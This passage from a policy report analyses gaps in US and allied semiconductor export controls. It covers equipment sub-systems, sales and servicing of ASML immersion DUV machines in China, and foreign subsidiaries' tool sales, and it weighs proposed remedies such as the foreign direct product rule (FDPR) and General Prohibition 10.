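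He thought the United States had built a "sound" system for equipment made by its own companies, and that the main failure was that allied rules did not match. He recommended diplomacy, followed by the FDPR if diplomacy did not succeed "in the near term". American officials had already been negotiating with allies since 2022. He had helped draft the White House's plan, and four months after the White House named the gap, he still described the gap as open and asked for the same remedies.

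The subcommittee's hearing could publicise the problem but could not change the EAR. Members of Congress later turned to legislation, including the MATCH Act. A House amendment drafted in June 2026 would have declared that the government should align controls on chipmaking equipment "and components" with its allies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also have set a 90-day deadline for work to identify the most important equipment and facilities.

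### From the February pause to the November rule

Reuters reported on 12 February 2026 that the administration had shelved several technology measures aimed at China before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi (Semafor, *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs*, 2026). According to the full Reuters text, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), the measures included a ban on China Telecom's US operations, limits on selling Chinese equipment to US data centres, and bans on US sales of TP-Link routers and of Chinese electric trucks and buses. None of the shelved measures was an export control.

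The report is therefore only indirect evidence about sub-systems, but it involves the same officials. Two of Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who heads BIS, had delayed the measures through much of 2025 while seeking agreement from Lutnick and the White House. After the October truce, leaders told staff in the responsible office to concentrate on Iran and Russia. Commerce said it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Reuters she expected no new export controls before Trump's visit to Beijing, because China could respond by restricting rare earths.

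Also in February, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter. They asked for a briefing within a month on the administration's plan and timetable for securing allied cooperation, according to the components distributor IBS Electronics in *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools*. The AI Action Plan had called for such a plan seven months earlier. The request suggests that these lawmakers, including two committee chairs from the president's party, had not seen one.

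On 26 February BIS sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The blog Chemical Facility Security News, which follows federal rulemaking, reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that OIRA had announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 March. According to its description of the rule, BIS intended to repeal parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports from the last days of the Biden administration, and replace them with a simpler system for selling American AI technology abroad. The description did not mention chipmaking tools or their parts.

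In April 2026 Commerce restricted American companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to a leading Chinese chipmaker, although American companies already faced the tightest controls. In a policy brief of 29 April, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) supported the action but doubted that it could stop China from expanding its contract chipmaking. FDD observed that Tokyo Electron was still selling "key inputs" to Chinese firms and that ASML was still servicing machines they already had. It wanted Washington to negotiate with Tokyo and Amsterdam and to raise the possibility of using the FDPR.

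BIS sent another draft rule to OIRA on 4 June, this time an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), it rests on a 2018 law that lets BIS control "emerging and foundational technologies". BIS could in principle use that law to control sub-systems. The draft's contents are unknown, and there is no sign that BIS had published it by early December.

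BIS came closest to a commitment in its regulatory plan for 2026. Miller & Chevalier report that the agency said it would implement the export-control parts of the AI Action Plan, which the firm counts as including sub-systems, and formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, on 19 November, seven weeks late. The new rule's summary lists three other changes, which concern data centres serving Chinese companies, chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and chip manufacturers' checks on their customers, but does not mention sub-systems.

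### Whether BIS has issued a sub-system rule

A September 2026 headline on the news site V³ News, *Commerce imposes new semiconductor export controls on China*, seems to contradict this account. The site described the event as having "immediate legal effect", but the page has no article under the headline and identifies no rule. No known BIS publication matches it. The headline is not good evidence that BIS acted on sub-systems, because it remains unclear what these controls were or whether the headline was accurate.

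As of early December 2026, no known BIS rule carries out the plan's recommendation. This finding is based on searches of news and law-firm coverage, BIS's agenda and regulatory plan, and the summary of the November rule, but not on a complete check of the Federal Register. It could have missed a small amendment to one control-list entry or private letters to individual suppliers. Law firms would almost certainly have written about a broad new control on generators, pumps and valves, because it would have affected many companies.

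The reasons for the inaction are harder to establish. Trade talks are the most obvious one, but they cannot fully explain it, because BIS could still issue a major restriction on Chinese companies when the administration wanted one, as it did with the November 2026 rule. Miller & Chevalier also mention heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* adds that the war in Iran occupied senior officials from late February 2026. The structure of the gap may also have mattered, because a rule that applied only to American sub-systems would have angered Beijing but closed only the smaller part of the gap, leaving Japanese and European suppliers free to sell.

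### Options for controlling sub-systems

The RF generators from the previous section show how the possible measures differ. Suppose the American model is EAR99, because a manufacturer also uses it in a glass-coating machine, and the buyer is a Chinese toolmaker not on the Entity List. Neither the American nor the Japanese supplier currently needs a licence for the sale. The table shows what each measure would change if a government adopted it alone.

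| Measure | American generator | Japanese generator |
|---|---|---|
| BIS lists such generators by technical parameter | Needs a US licence | Usually no licence |
| BIS controls all parts going to Chinese toolmakers | Needs a US licence | Usually no licence |
| BIS puts the toolmaker on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation and ends Japan's exemption | Needs a US licence | Needs a US licence |
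| Japan controls parts going to Chinese toolmakers | No licence | Needs a Japanese licence |

One option is for BIS to write a control-list entry for each important sub-system based on its technical parameters, as it already does for some valves in ECCN 2A226. An entry for generators might depend on how stable their power output is, and one for gas-delivery units on how accurately they measure small flows. Selling a generator above the threshold to any buyer in China would require a licence, even if other types of machine also use it. This would avoid the "specially designed" test and the need to identify the final buyer.

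The hard part is choosing the thresholds. Other industries use generators and pumps too, so a low threshold would restrict a large trade that has nothing to do with chips. A high one would encourage suppliers to sell models just below it, as Nvidia did with the A800. BIS would need engineers who know the products well, and it would have to revise the thresholds as ordinary industrial equipment improved.

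New entries would also change the arithmetic of the de minimis rule. Take the earlier example of a $10 million foreign tool with $2 million of controlled US parts. Suppose it also contains $1 million of American generators and pumps that need no licence for China and so do not count. If BIS listed them, the controlled share would rise:

($2 million + $1 million) ÷ $10 million = 30%

Listing the American parts inside the foreign tool would push it past the 25% threshold and make it subject to the EAR, giving BIS authority over it. But the toolmaker could bring the share back to 20% by buying its generators and pumps in Japan, and American suppliers would then lose a customer outside China as well.

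**Controlling all parts going to Chinese toolmakers.** The existing end-use control on toolmaking covers only items on the control list. BIS could extend it to every item subject to the EAR, as it has done for goods used to make chips at advanced Chinese fabs. This would not require technical thresholds. Alternatively, BIS could put every remaining Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List. McGuire recommends listing them all, along with all their affiliates.

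Either version would cover ordinary goods such as cables and bearings, for which a Chinese toolmaker can easily find another supplier. The end-use version would also depend on the exporter knowing what the buyer makes, which is difficult to find out when the sale goes through a distributor. The Entity List version would need constant additions, and BIS made none in the first half of 2026. Neither version would cover a generator designed and built in Japan.

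To reach that generator through the FDPR, BIS would have to give Chinese toolmakers the Footnote 5 designation and suspend the exemption for allied countries. McGuire suggests that the United States apply the rule everywhere, then exempt each country once its own controls are fully equivalent. He says the United States took the same general approach in 2022 to build the coalition against Russia. If a country did not fully match the American rules, BIS could exempt only the sales that the country controlled itself and apply the FDPR to the rest.

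McGuire argues that toolmakers cannot avoid such a rule by redesigning their tools, because every chipmaking tool contains a chip and nobody can make advanced chips without American technology. The argument is weaker for sub-systems. An RF generator has chips in its control circuits, but a ceramic wafer chuck or a simple valve may have none. To cover those parts, BIS would have to show that the supplier made them with American technology or equipment, which is harder than showing that they contain a chip.

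Some evidence suggests that the FDPR works. McGuire points out that US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after BIS introduced the December 2024 rules. That evidence covers only three months, though, and only American companies selling complete tools. Nobody yet knows how a Japanese parts maker would respond if Washington told it to stop a sale that Tokyo allowed.

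The supplier countries could close the allied side of the gap themselves by matching the American controls. Japan matters most because it is the largest allied supplier. It would need either its own version of the American control on parts for toolmaking or a list of Chinese toolmakers that its companies could not supply without a licence. Germany, Switzerland and Britain would also have to control some products, or a Chinese toolmaker could buy its generators, valves and pumps there.

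The United States has some leverage because, according to McGuire, the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on sophisticated components that only American companies make. But the allies have reasons to hesitate, since their suppliers would give up sales that are legal today and their economies would be exposed to any Chinese retaliation. The AI Action Plan promised incentives for allies but did not specify them.

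### The dispute over cost and Chinese self-sufficiency

The main objection to controlling sub-systems is that it would cost American suppliers sales while pushing China to make the parts itself. Ball, who wanted tighter controls, accepted the first point, telling the House subcommittee that unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment can harm American companies and help their foreign competitors. He said the United States had "the worst of both worlds", bearing much of the policy's cost and getting little of its benefit. He saw matching allied controls as the answer.

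Most public figures on the cost of export controls concern toolmakers. Lam Research earned $2.89 billion, or 35% of its revenue, from China in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). That share was down from 43% a year earlier, and Lam said that licence rules had already reduced its Chinese sales. When BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025, Applied Materials warned that it could lose about $600 million in the following fiscal year (TrendForce, 2025). BIS soon suspended the rule, so the forecast was never fully tested. None of these figures measures how much American sub-system makers earn from Chinese toolmakers.

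The loss would also vary by component. Where only American companies make a component, Chinese buyers have no other supplier, so competitors don't gain the sale. A unilateral control therefore makes most sense for these few components. For the rest, such as RF generators, most of the benefit depends on allies imposing controls too.

The second half of the objection is that Chinese fabs that can no longer count on foreign supply have to try Chinese machines, even if they would rather buy proven American or Japanese ones. That gives Chinese toolmakers revenue and, perhaps more usefully, the chance to find and fix faults on a working production line. Chinese makers of pumps and generators would benefit in the same way if the toolmakers lost access to foreign ones.

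Companies outside China may respond in a similar way. The Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported in August that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix were quietly testing Chinese chipmaking equipment, in case the United States tightened its rules on exports and maintenance. The Chinese machines were 20–30% cheaper than Western ones. The tests may not lead to orders, but if they do, US controls will have unintentionally helped Chinese toolmakers sell to two of the world's largest memory makers.

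To address this, McGuire has proposed banning sales of Chinese chipmaking tools in the United States and telling every fab in the world that it may use American tools or Chinese tools but not both. Samsung and SK Hynix could hardly give up American tools, so they would have to stop buying Chinese ones. The proposal would protect American toolmakers' market, but it would also let the US government decide what an allied company may install in its own factory.

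Supporters of controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient anyway. McGuire testified that it had "long sought" to lead in both chips and chipmaking equipment. The dates support this. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and included the industry in its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. The United States first put a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List in 2018 and introduced broad controls in 2022. On this view, selling China more parts would make the effort easier rather than persuade China to abandon it.

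The history shows that US controls did not create China's ambition, but they may have affected the pace of its progress. Subsidies can pay for a new etching tool, but losing access to the foreign alternative is what makes a fab manager want to use it. McGuire reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. Subsidies and US restrictions were both at work in those years, so the figure fits either explanation. In July 2026 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily relayed a report that a Chinese company had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines (*US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough*, 2026). Even if the report is true, it doesn't show how much of that progress would have happened without the controls.

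The objection is weaker against controls on sub-systems than against controls on complete tools. A ban on an American etching tool sends a customer to Naura or AMEC, which can still serve that customer if they can buy foreign generators and pumps. Controlling tools but not parts therefore favours Chinese toolmakers. A parts control that allies joined would remove their access to foreign parts, but it would also give China's own makers of pumps and generators the protected market that toolmakers have today. Whether it slowed China overall would depend on how quickly those parts makers could reach the necessary quality, and there is no good public estimate of that.

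Rhodium Group noted that Chinese toolmakers were already stockpiling components before the plan came out. The White House then announced that it wanted to control sub-systems, but the parts stayed on sale for at least another sixteen months. There is no direct evidence of how Chinese toolmakers responded, but they had every reason to stockpile more parts and test replacements, so any control that BIS adopts now will probably take longer to have an effect than one adopted in 2025.

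## Immersion DUV lithography machines: sales and servicing in China

Chinese toolmakers can build an etching tool from foreign sub-systems, but they do not yet supply enough immersion lithography machines for Chinese fabs, which buy complete machines instead, mostly from ASML. Export rules let many of these fabs buy older immersion models to make older chips, but those models can also make 7-nanometre chips. ASML is also allowed to maintain its machines at advanced Chinese fabs where American companies are not allowed to work.

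### How a machine for older chips can make advanced ones

Engineers estimate the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure with this formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of the narrowest line. Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 stands for everything else, including the mask, the shape of the light source and the light-sensitive coating. Physics limits k1 to 0.25 or more for a single exposure, and a good fab can reach about 0.28:

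0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

One exposure can therefore print lines 40 nanometres wide with gaps of 40 nanometres, which is a pitch of 80 nanometres. The finest wires on a 28-nanometre chip have a pitch of about 90 nanometres, so one exposure is enough. On a typical 7-nanometre chip, the finest wires have a pitch of about 40 nanometres, and the fins of silicon that form the transistors are closer still. An EUV machine can print those wires in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A fab using an immersion machine has to build up the pattern in stages.

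The simplest way is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each exposure has a pitch of 80 nanometres, but together they give 40. The alignment between exposures, which engineers call "overlay", must be accurate. If the lines are 20 nanometres wide and the second set is 3 nanometres off, the gaps on either side of a line will be 17 and 23 nanometres instead of 20 each.

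Another method, self-aligned double patterning, avoids much of the overlay problem. The fab prints one set of lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, which halves the pitch. The fab can repeat the process, using the walls as the new lines:

80 nm → 40 nm → 20 nm

The walls form closed loops, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate lines. It also needs many more rounds of deposition and etching.

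Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, put the cost in steps as follows. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. That adds between 12 and 36 exposures. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. (A scanner is a lithography machine that exposes the wafer in a sweeping motion.)

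Extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose that every additional exposure, with its etching and deposition, spoils 1% of the chips that were still good:

0.99¹² ≈ 89%

0.99³⁶ ≈ 70%

With these invented but modest error rates, the fab loses between 11% and 30% of its chips to the additional steps alone. The losses grow at more advanced nodes. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. That estimate was a projection, from a March 2025 news report on a process SMIC had not yet finished. Most chipmakers would buy an EUV machine rather than accept such costs, but SMIC cannot buy one, and Huawei has few other places to get its chips made.

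### Which machines need a licence

ASML's immersion machines all use the same wavelength and reach the same numerical aperture, so its older and newer models have the same resolution limit. The newer models are faster and have better overlay, and overlay matters more as a fab adds exposures. BIS therefore uses overlay to distinguish them, controlling machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less for all of China and applying narrower controls to those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. ASML's NXT:1980i has an overlay of about 1.6 nanometres, just outside the stricter limit.

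*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, lists the controls by model. In late 2023, the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion models to all of China. The United States used the 0% de minimis threshold that BIS introduced in October 2023 to require a licence for two older models, but only when they were going to certain advanced fabs. In September 2024, the Dutch government brought the older models under its own licensing, which ended the US requirement for machines shipped from the Netherlands.

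| ASML models | Government requiring a licence | Chinese buyers affected | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | Netherlands | All | Late 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | United States | Certain advanced fabs | Late 2023, until the Dutch rule replaced it |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Netherlands | All, with approvals for some older-chip fabs | September 2024 |

The gap is in the last row. Ball told the House subcommittee that the Dutch government allows exports of the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for making older chips. A licensing officer can check who the buyer is and what it plans to make, but the machine can do the more advanced work wherever it goes. If a company bought the machine openly for a 28-nanometre line and SMIC or another company later used it to make 7-nanometre chips, the original sale may have been lawful and still have defeated the aim of the control.

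Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese fabs upgraded ASML machines for advanced work after ASML had shipped them legally. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that could help convert DUV machines for multipatterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres doubt that this will stop Chinese companies from writing their own. Better alignment software could make the 0.1-nanometre difference between the NXT:1980i and the stricter US limit matter less.

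Japan matters less to this gap, although Japan's Nikon also makes immersion machines. ASML accounts for about 90% of the world's shipments, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and Japan already controls exports of immersion lithography. A complete ban would still have to include Nikon, because a Chinese fab could otherwise try to buy from it.

### How many machines China has bought

McGuire testified that China bought 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, compared with 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The Select Committee, which got its data from ASML and the other large toolmakers, found that China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% of units in the 2022 financial year to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

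As export rules changed, Chinese companies' orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the slightly older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The Dutch restrictions worked on the models they covered, but fabs could replace much of the lost capacity with the 1980i. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the Netherlands' delay in controlling the 1980i gave Chinese fabs about two years to stockpile it. The delay cannot fully explain these purchases, since the Dutch government continued to approve some sales after September 2024.

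*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) relays a count of 343 immersion machines in China, with 270 ASML machines able to make 7-nanometre chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer who reports 30 years of work in lithography, puts the number in operation at about 350 and their value at more than $25 billion. The two figures are close and may come from the same count.

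China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* puts it at 33% in 2025, and *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expected about 20% in 2026. These percentages do not show how many immersion machines China is buying. ASML sells much more expensive EUV machines to customers elsewhere, and growth in those sales lowers China's share even if Chinese fabs buy as many machines as before.

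### What the fleet could produce

Fedasiuk and Torres estimated how many advanced chips China could make with the machines it bought in 2024. They began with the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide and assigned 70% of them, about 90, to China. They assumed that most were from the NXT:1980i family and could expose 275–330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, one machine running without a break would manage:

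275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million exposures a year

They concluded that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7-nanometre wafer starts (wafers on which a fab begins production). They also thought the whole fleet could "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and an AI chip may contain more than one.

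The estimate of several million wafers is generous. Ninety machines at full speed would make about 216 million exposures a year. If each wafer needs 80 ordinary lithography steps and 12–36 extra ones, and immersion machines do all of them, the result is:

216 million ÷ 116 ≈ 1.9 million wafers

216 million ÷ 92 ≈ 2.3 million wafers

Using older, non-immersion machines for the coarser layers would raise these numbers, while stops for maintenance, mask changes and test wafers would lower them. The calculation also assumes that all 90 machines make 7-nanometre chips, although Chinese fabs bought many immersion machines to make older chips and still use them for that. The figures for speed and lithography steps are not measurements of SMIC's performance. According to the notes in the AEI report, they come from a 2015 ASML press release and a 2016 trade article.

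The claim about Huawei's target is much safer. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large AI dies and only 20% of them work, the low yield that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Each wafer then gives 16 good dies:

1.6 million ÷ 16 = 100,000 wafers

At 116 exposures per wafer, Huawei's suppliers would need 11.6 million exposures. Five machines running at full speed all year could do that, or ten at half speed. Even if the true requirement were several times higher, because fabs also make 7-nanometre phone chips and waste more wafers than expected, it would use only a small part of a fleet of several hundred machines.

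Other factors therefore probably limit China's AI chip production more for now. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves name memory and packaging as bottlenecks along with logic chips, and say that China has only 1–2% of the chip capacity of the US-led industry. Yield and access to other tools matter too. Stopping new sales of immersion machines would limit China's expansion over several years, but might do little to reduce the number of AI chips it makes in the next year.

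### Who may service the machines

Toolmakers do much of their work after a sale. They replace worn parts, realign the optics and moving stages, update software and diagnose faults. US persons need a licence to do this work at an advanced Chinese fab. McGuire says the rule led all US companies to stop on-site and remote maintenance there.

Allied governments mostly do not restrict the same work. According to McGuire, allied companies still have staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including some run by SMIC and Huawei. He believes these staff help the fabs expand and improve their yields, and that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML.

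ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, one of seven it highlighted in its 2024 annual report. The Select Committee found that in 2023 and 2024 the company applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee examined. ASML needed those licences because some of the items came under US jurisdiction, but it could still send most parts from the Netherlands without BIS approval. The committee did not accuse ASML of breaking any law.

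The United States already has limited control over servicing because some important parts that wear out with use are American and remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include light sources from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California. Dutch engineers, Dutch parts and most routine repairs are not under the same control.

### How long the machines would last without ASML

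The most specific estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) predicted that cutting off maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet "in just a year", and said that continued servicing could extend a machine's life to as long as 30 years.

CNAS based its prediction on an unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, who said that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. Fedasiuk and Torres give the same interval but cite CNAS for it, so they do not provide independent support. The interval also leaves open the most important question, which is how badly a machine would perform if someone less skilled serviced it or the fab postponed the work.

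ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees with CNAS. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, describes his remarks at a Semafor event that November. Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, others would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to equipment from some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs were still running. ASML earns money from servicing in China, so he has a strong reason to argue that a ban would fail.

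His example still has some support from McGuire, who wants a ban. McGuire reports that SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, has kept operating and expanding although it is cut off from all US technology. Its American machines, like immersion scanners, need expert maintenance, so SMIC has evidently found ways to keep production going without their makers' engineers. This is only a partial test, because allied companies were still helping the fab and an immersion scanner is harder to maintain than most other tools.

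There is little public evidence on how many spare scanner parts Chinese fabs have stored. Rhodium Group found that Chinese toolmakers had stockpiled components, but parts for etching tools cannot be used to repair scanners. The scanners already in China may be the largest reserve of spare parts, because a fab could take parts from some machines to keep others working. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that fabs are also building up local maintenance more quickly, but it gives no figures on their staff, parts or success.

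Losing servicing would probably affect advanced chips first. A machine whose overlay worsened from 1.6 to 3 nanometres would spoil many 7-nanometre chips but could still do plenty of less demanding work. Chinese fabs could respond by reserving their best engineers and parts for a few machines. If four-fifths of the 270 machines in Shilov's count became useless for advanced work, 54 would remain, more than Huawei's 2026 target seems to need. CNAS may well be right that yields and capacity would fall noticeably within a year, but the evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that advanced production would stop.

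@lithos_graphein argues that a ban would be dangerous even if it reduced output. The writer expects Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, to take over the servicing and be free to take the machines apart. The company would also get machine data that the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to develop new models. Fouquet likewise warned that ASML would lose control of the machines if it left.

Chinese fabs already have the machines, but a fab that depends on ASML for repairs has a reason not to dismantle them, because it has to protect that relationship. A ban on servicing would remove that reason. The data could be more valuable than the hardware, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much it would help. The same writer says China has failed at lithography for nearly two decades because there are no shortcuts, which makes it less likely that access to old machines would quickly produce a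 competitive new one.

### Banning sales to the whole country

McGuire proposes a US control on all DUV lithography machines, including the NXT:1980i, that would apply to the whole of China. BIS already describes these machines in ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994, but restricts them only for certain Chinese fabs. It could extend those entries to every buyer in China and adopt a policy of refusing licences. Officials would then no longer have to decide whether a buyer's 28-nanometre project was genuine.

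That change would have little effect on ASML unless the Dutch government took part or BIS also removed the exemptions that keep most Dutch-made machines outside US control. The Dutch route is simpler because the Netherlands already requires licences for the older immersion models and could stop approving them for China without writing a new control. Japan would have to do the same for Nikon's machines. CNAS and AEI both favour agreement with the allies and would use the FDPR only as a last resort.

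Fedasiuk and Torres suggest defining the controlled machines by measures of capability such as overlay, wavelength and aperture, which they say would leave some immersion machines unrestricted. Few could be left out, because every immersion machine has nearly the same resolution and the NXT:1980i is already good enough for 7-nanometre chips. A threshold that covered the NXT:1980i would also cover most of the immersion machines Chinese fabs want to buy.

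They also cite a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips that SMIC tested for 7-nanometre production. The example shows what multipatterning can do. But according to the title of the article they cite, a Chinese company built the machine, so export controls could not have stopped SMIC from getting it.

McGuire and the Select Committee both propose a wider control that would restrict every chipmaking tool able to process 300-millimetre wafers. Fabs make all advanced chips on wafers of this size, so the control would cover every tool that can work on an advanced line. Exporters can also tell immediately whether a tool takes 300-millimetre wafers, which would remove most disputes over technical thresholds and the buyer's plans. The Select Committee would also restrict related components and materials.

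AEI's figures support an argument for this broader control that AEI itself does not make. If China already has more immersion machines than it needs for its present AI chip production, banning new ones will take years to have much effect. Multipatterning relies heavily on etching and deposition tools, so a shortage of them could limit advanced production sooner. The argument is weaker because Chinese toolmakers are much better at etching and deposition than at lithography, and could replace some of the foreign tools.

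Most fabs working at 90 nanometres or below also use 300-millimetre wafers, so the control would stop much of China's growth in older chips too, as McGuire intends. He reports that China made 34% of the world's older chips in 2023 and that one projection puts its share at 47% by 2027. The five large toolmakers received $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue, according to the Select Committee. A large part of that revenue would be at risk, though not all of it came from 300-millimetre tools. A ban limited to immersion lithography would put much less revenue at risk, mostly ASML's.

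### Restricting maintenance

The Dutch government could require ASML to get a licence before maintaining machines in China, supplying parts for them or updating their software. It would have to choose whether to apply the rule to particular fabs or particular machines. McGuire's proposal covers advanced fabs. It would spare ordinary producers of older chips but miss any fab that had hidden its advanced work. Fedasiuk and Torres would cover any machine above a technical threshold, whoever owned it. That would include machines in unlisted fabs, but it would also cut off this support for many machines that make chips for cars and household goods.

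If the Netherlands refuses, McGuire wants BIS to use General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. This rule forbids anyone to use, sell, store, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The prohibition can apply to foreign companies as well as Americans, so it could cover ASML's Dutch engineers.

McGuire argues that advanced fabs with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List have probably obtained some tools or components illegally, or will probably make chips that break US rules, and that BIS could issue guidance saying so. The guidance would put every company on notice, so any company that wanted to service or use chipmaking equipment in those fabs would need a licence. McGuire would exempt countries that adopted equivalent restrictions.

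CNAS calls the legal basis for stopping allied servicing "clear", citing the same two suspected violations. The case is harder to make for an individual ASML scanner, because General Prohibition 10 concerns a violation connected with a particular item. An illegally obtained American etching tool does not by itself make the Dutch scanner beside it unlawful. The scanner may also fall outside the EAR, because the Netherlands has an exemption from the FDPRs for chipmaking tools. BIS would have a stronger case if the scanner contained a smuggled part, or if BIS could show that the fab was about to use a scanner subject to the EAR to make chips for a customer legally barred from receiving them.

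BIS has used General Prohibition 10 broadly before. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate the prohibition, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them in breach of US controls. BIS could connect that suspected violation directly to the chips, whereas McGuire's proposal would extend the reasoning to all the equipment in a building. ASML or the Dutch government would probably contest this. BIS could avoid some of these problems by first ending the Dutch exemption, or by restricting the American parts and software that ASML uses in repairs.

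### Who has acknowledged the gaps, and what has changed

An early outside analysis, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, argued that measures adopted after the October 2022 US rules had still not closed the biggest gaps. The Dutch restrictions of late 2023 and September 2024 then covered more machines, and BIS added its software controls in December 2024. The clearest official acknowledgement of the remaining gaps came after these measures.

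In October 2025, the Select Committee acknowledged that Chinese companies were "aggressively acquiring" DUV machines that the rules barred only for certain buyers. It recommended a country-wide ban on the older immersion models. It also described ASML's continued servicing in China and asked the executive branch to align the allies' rules on servicing. The committee is part of the legislature and cannot change the EAR or Dutch licensing policy.

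The executive branch has been less consistent. CNAS reports that the United States has pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, which implies that officials saw the servicing as a problem. But Fouquet said in November 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the existing controls basically sufficient. This is a second-hand account from an executive who opposes new restrictions, and Bessent does not run the export control system. Still, it suggests that senior officials may disagree about whether the gap needs closing.

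By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the Netherlands was known to have banned the older immersion machines for all of China. Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would cover all immersion machines and further restrict servicing, according to *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The Dutch government and ASML opposed it. In late November, 快科技 reported that a servicing cut-off was still only under discussion.

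## Tools supplied by foreign subsidiaries and allied companies

ASML can service machines in advanced Chinese fabs because it works mainly under Dutch rules. Until December 2024, American toolmakers could also avoid some US controls by making and selling tools through foreign subsidiaries. BIS closed part of that loophole with two foreign direct product rules (FDPRs), but it exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling many tools to Chinese fabs that American companies could not supply.

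### How a subsidiary could sell what its parent could not

Before December 2024, many tools made abroad were not subject to the EAR because neither the de minimis rule nor the FDPRs covered them. For example, if an American company's factory in Singapore built an etching tool whose American parts needed no licence for China, the de minimis calculation put the tool's controlled American content at 0%, even if the buyer was a fab on the Entity List.

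Rhodium Group reported that US toolmakers had set up subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and put non-US persons in charge. This kept the sales outside the separate control on US persons' activities, and the subsidiaries continued to supply Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. CSIS wrote that US toolmakers had greatly expanded production abroad over five years to try to keep shipping to China without breaking the letter of the law.

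BIS acknowledged the gap in the same December 2024 rule that introduced the remedy. The agency wrote that Chinese "entities of concern" had continued to buy tools made outside the United States using US technology or components that depended on it. The statement covers tools made by foreign companies as well as by foreign subsidiaries of American ones.

### The Applied Materials case

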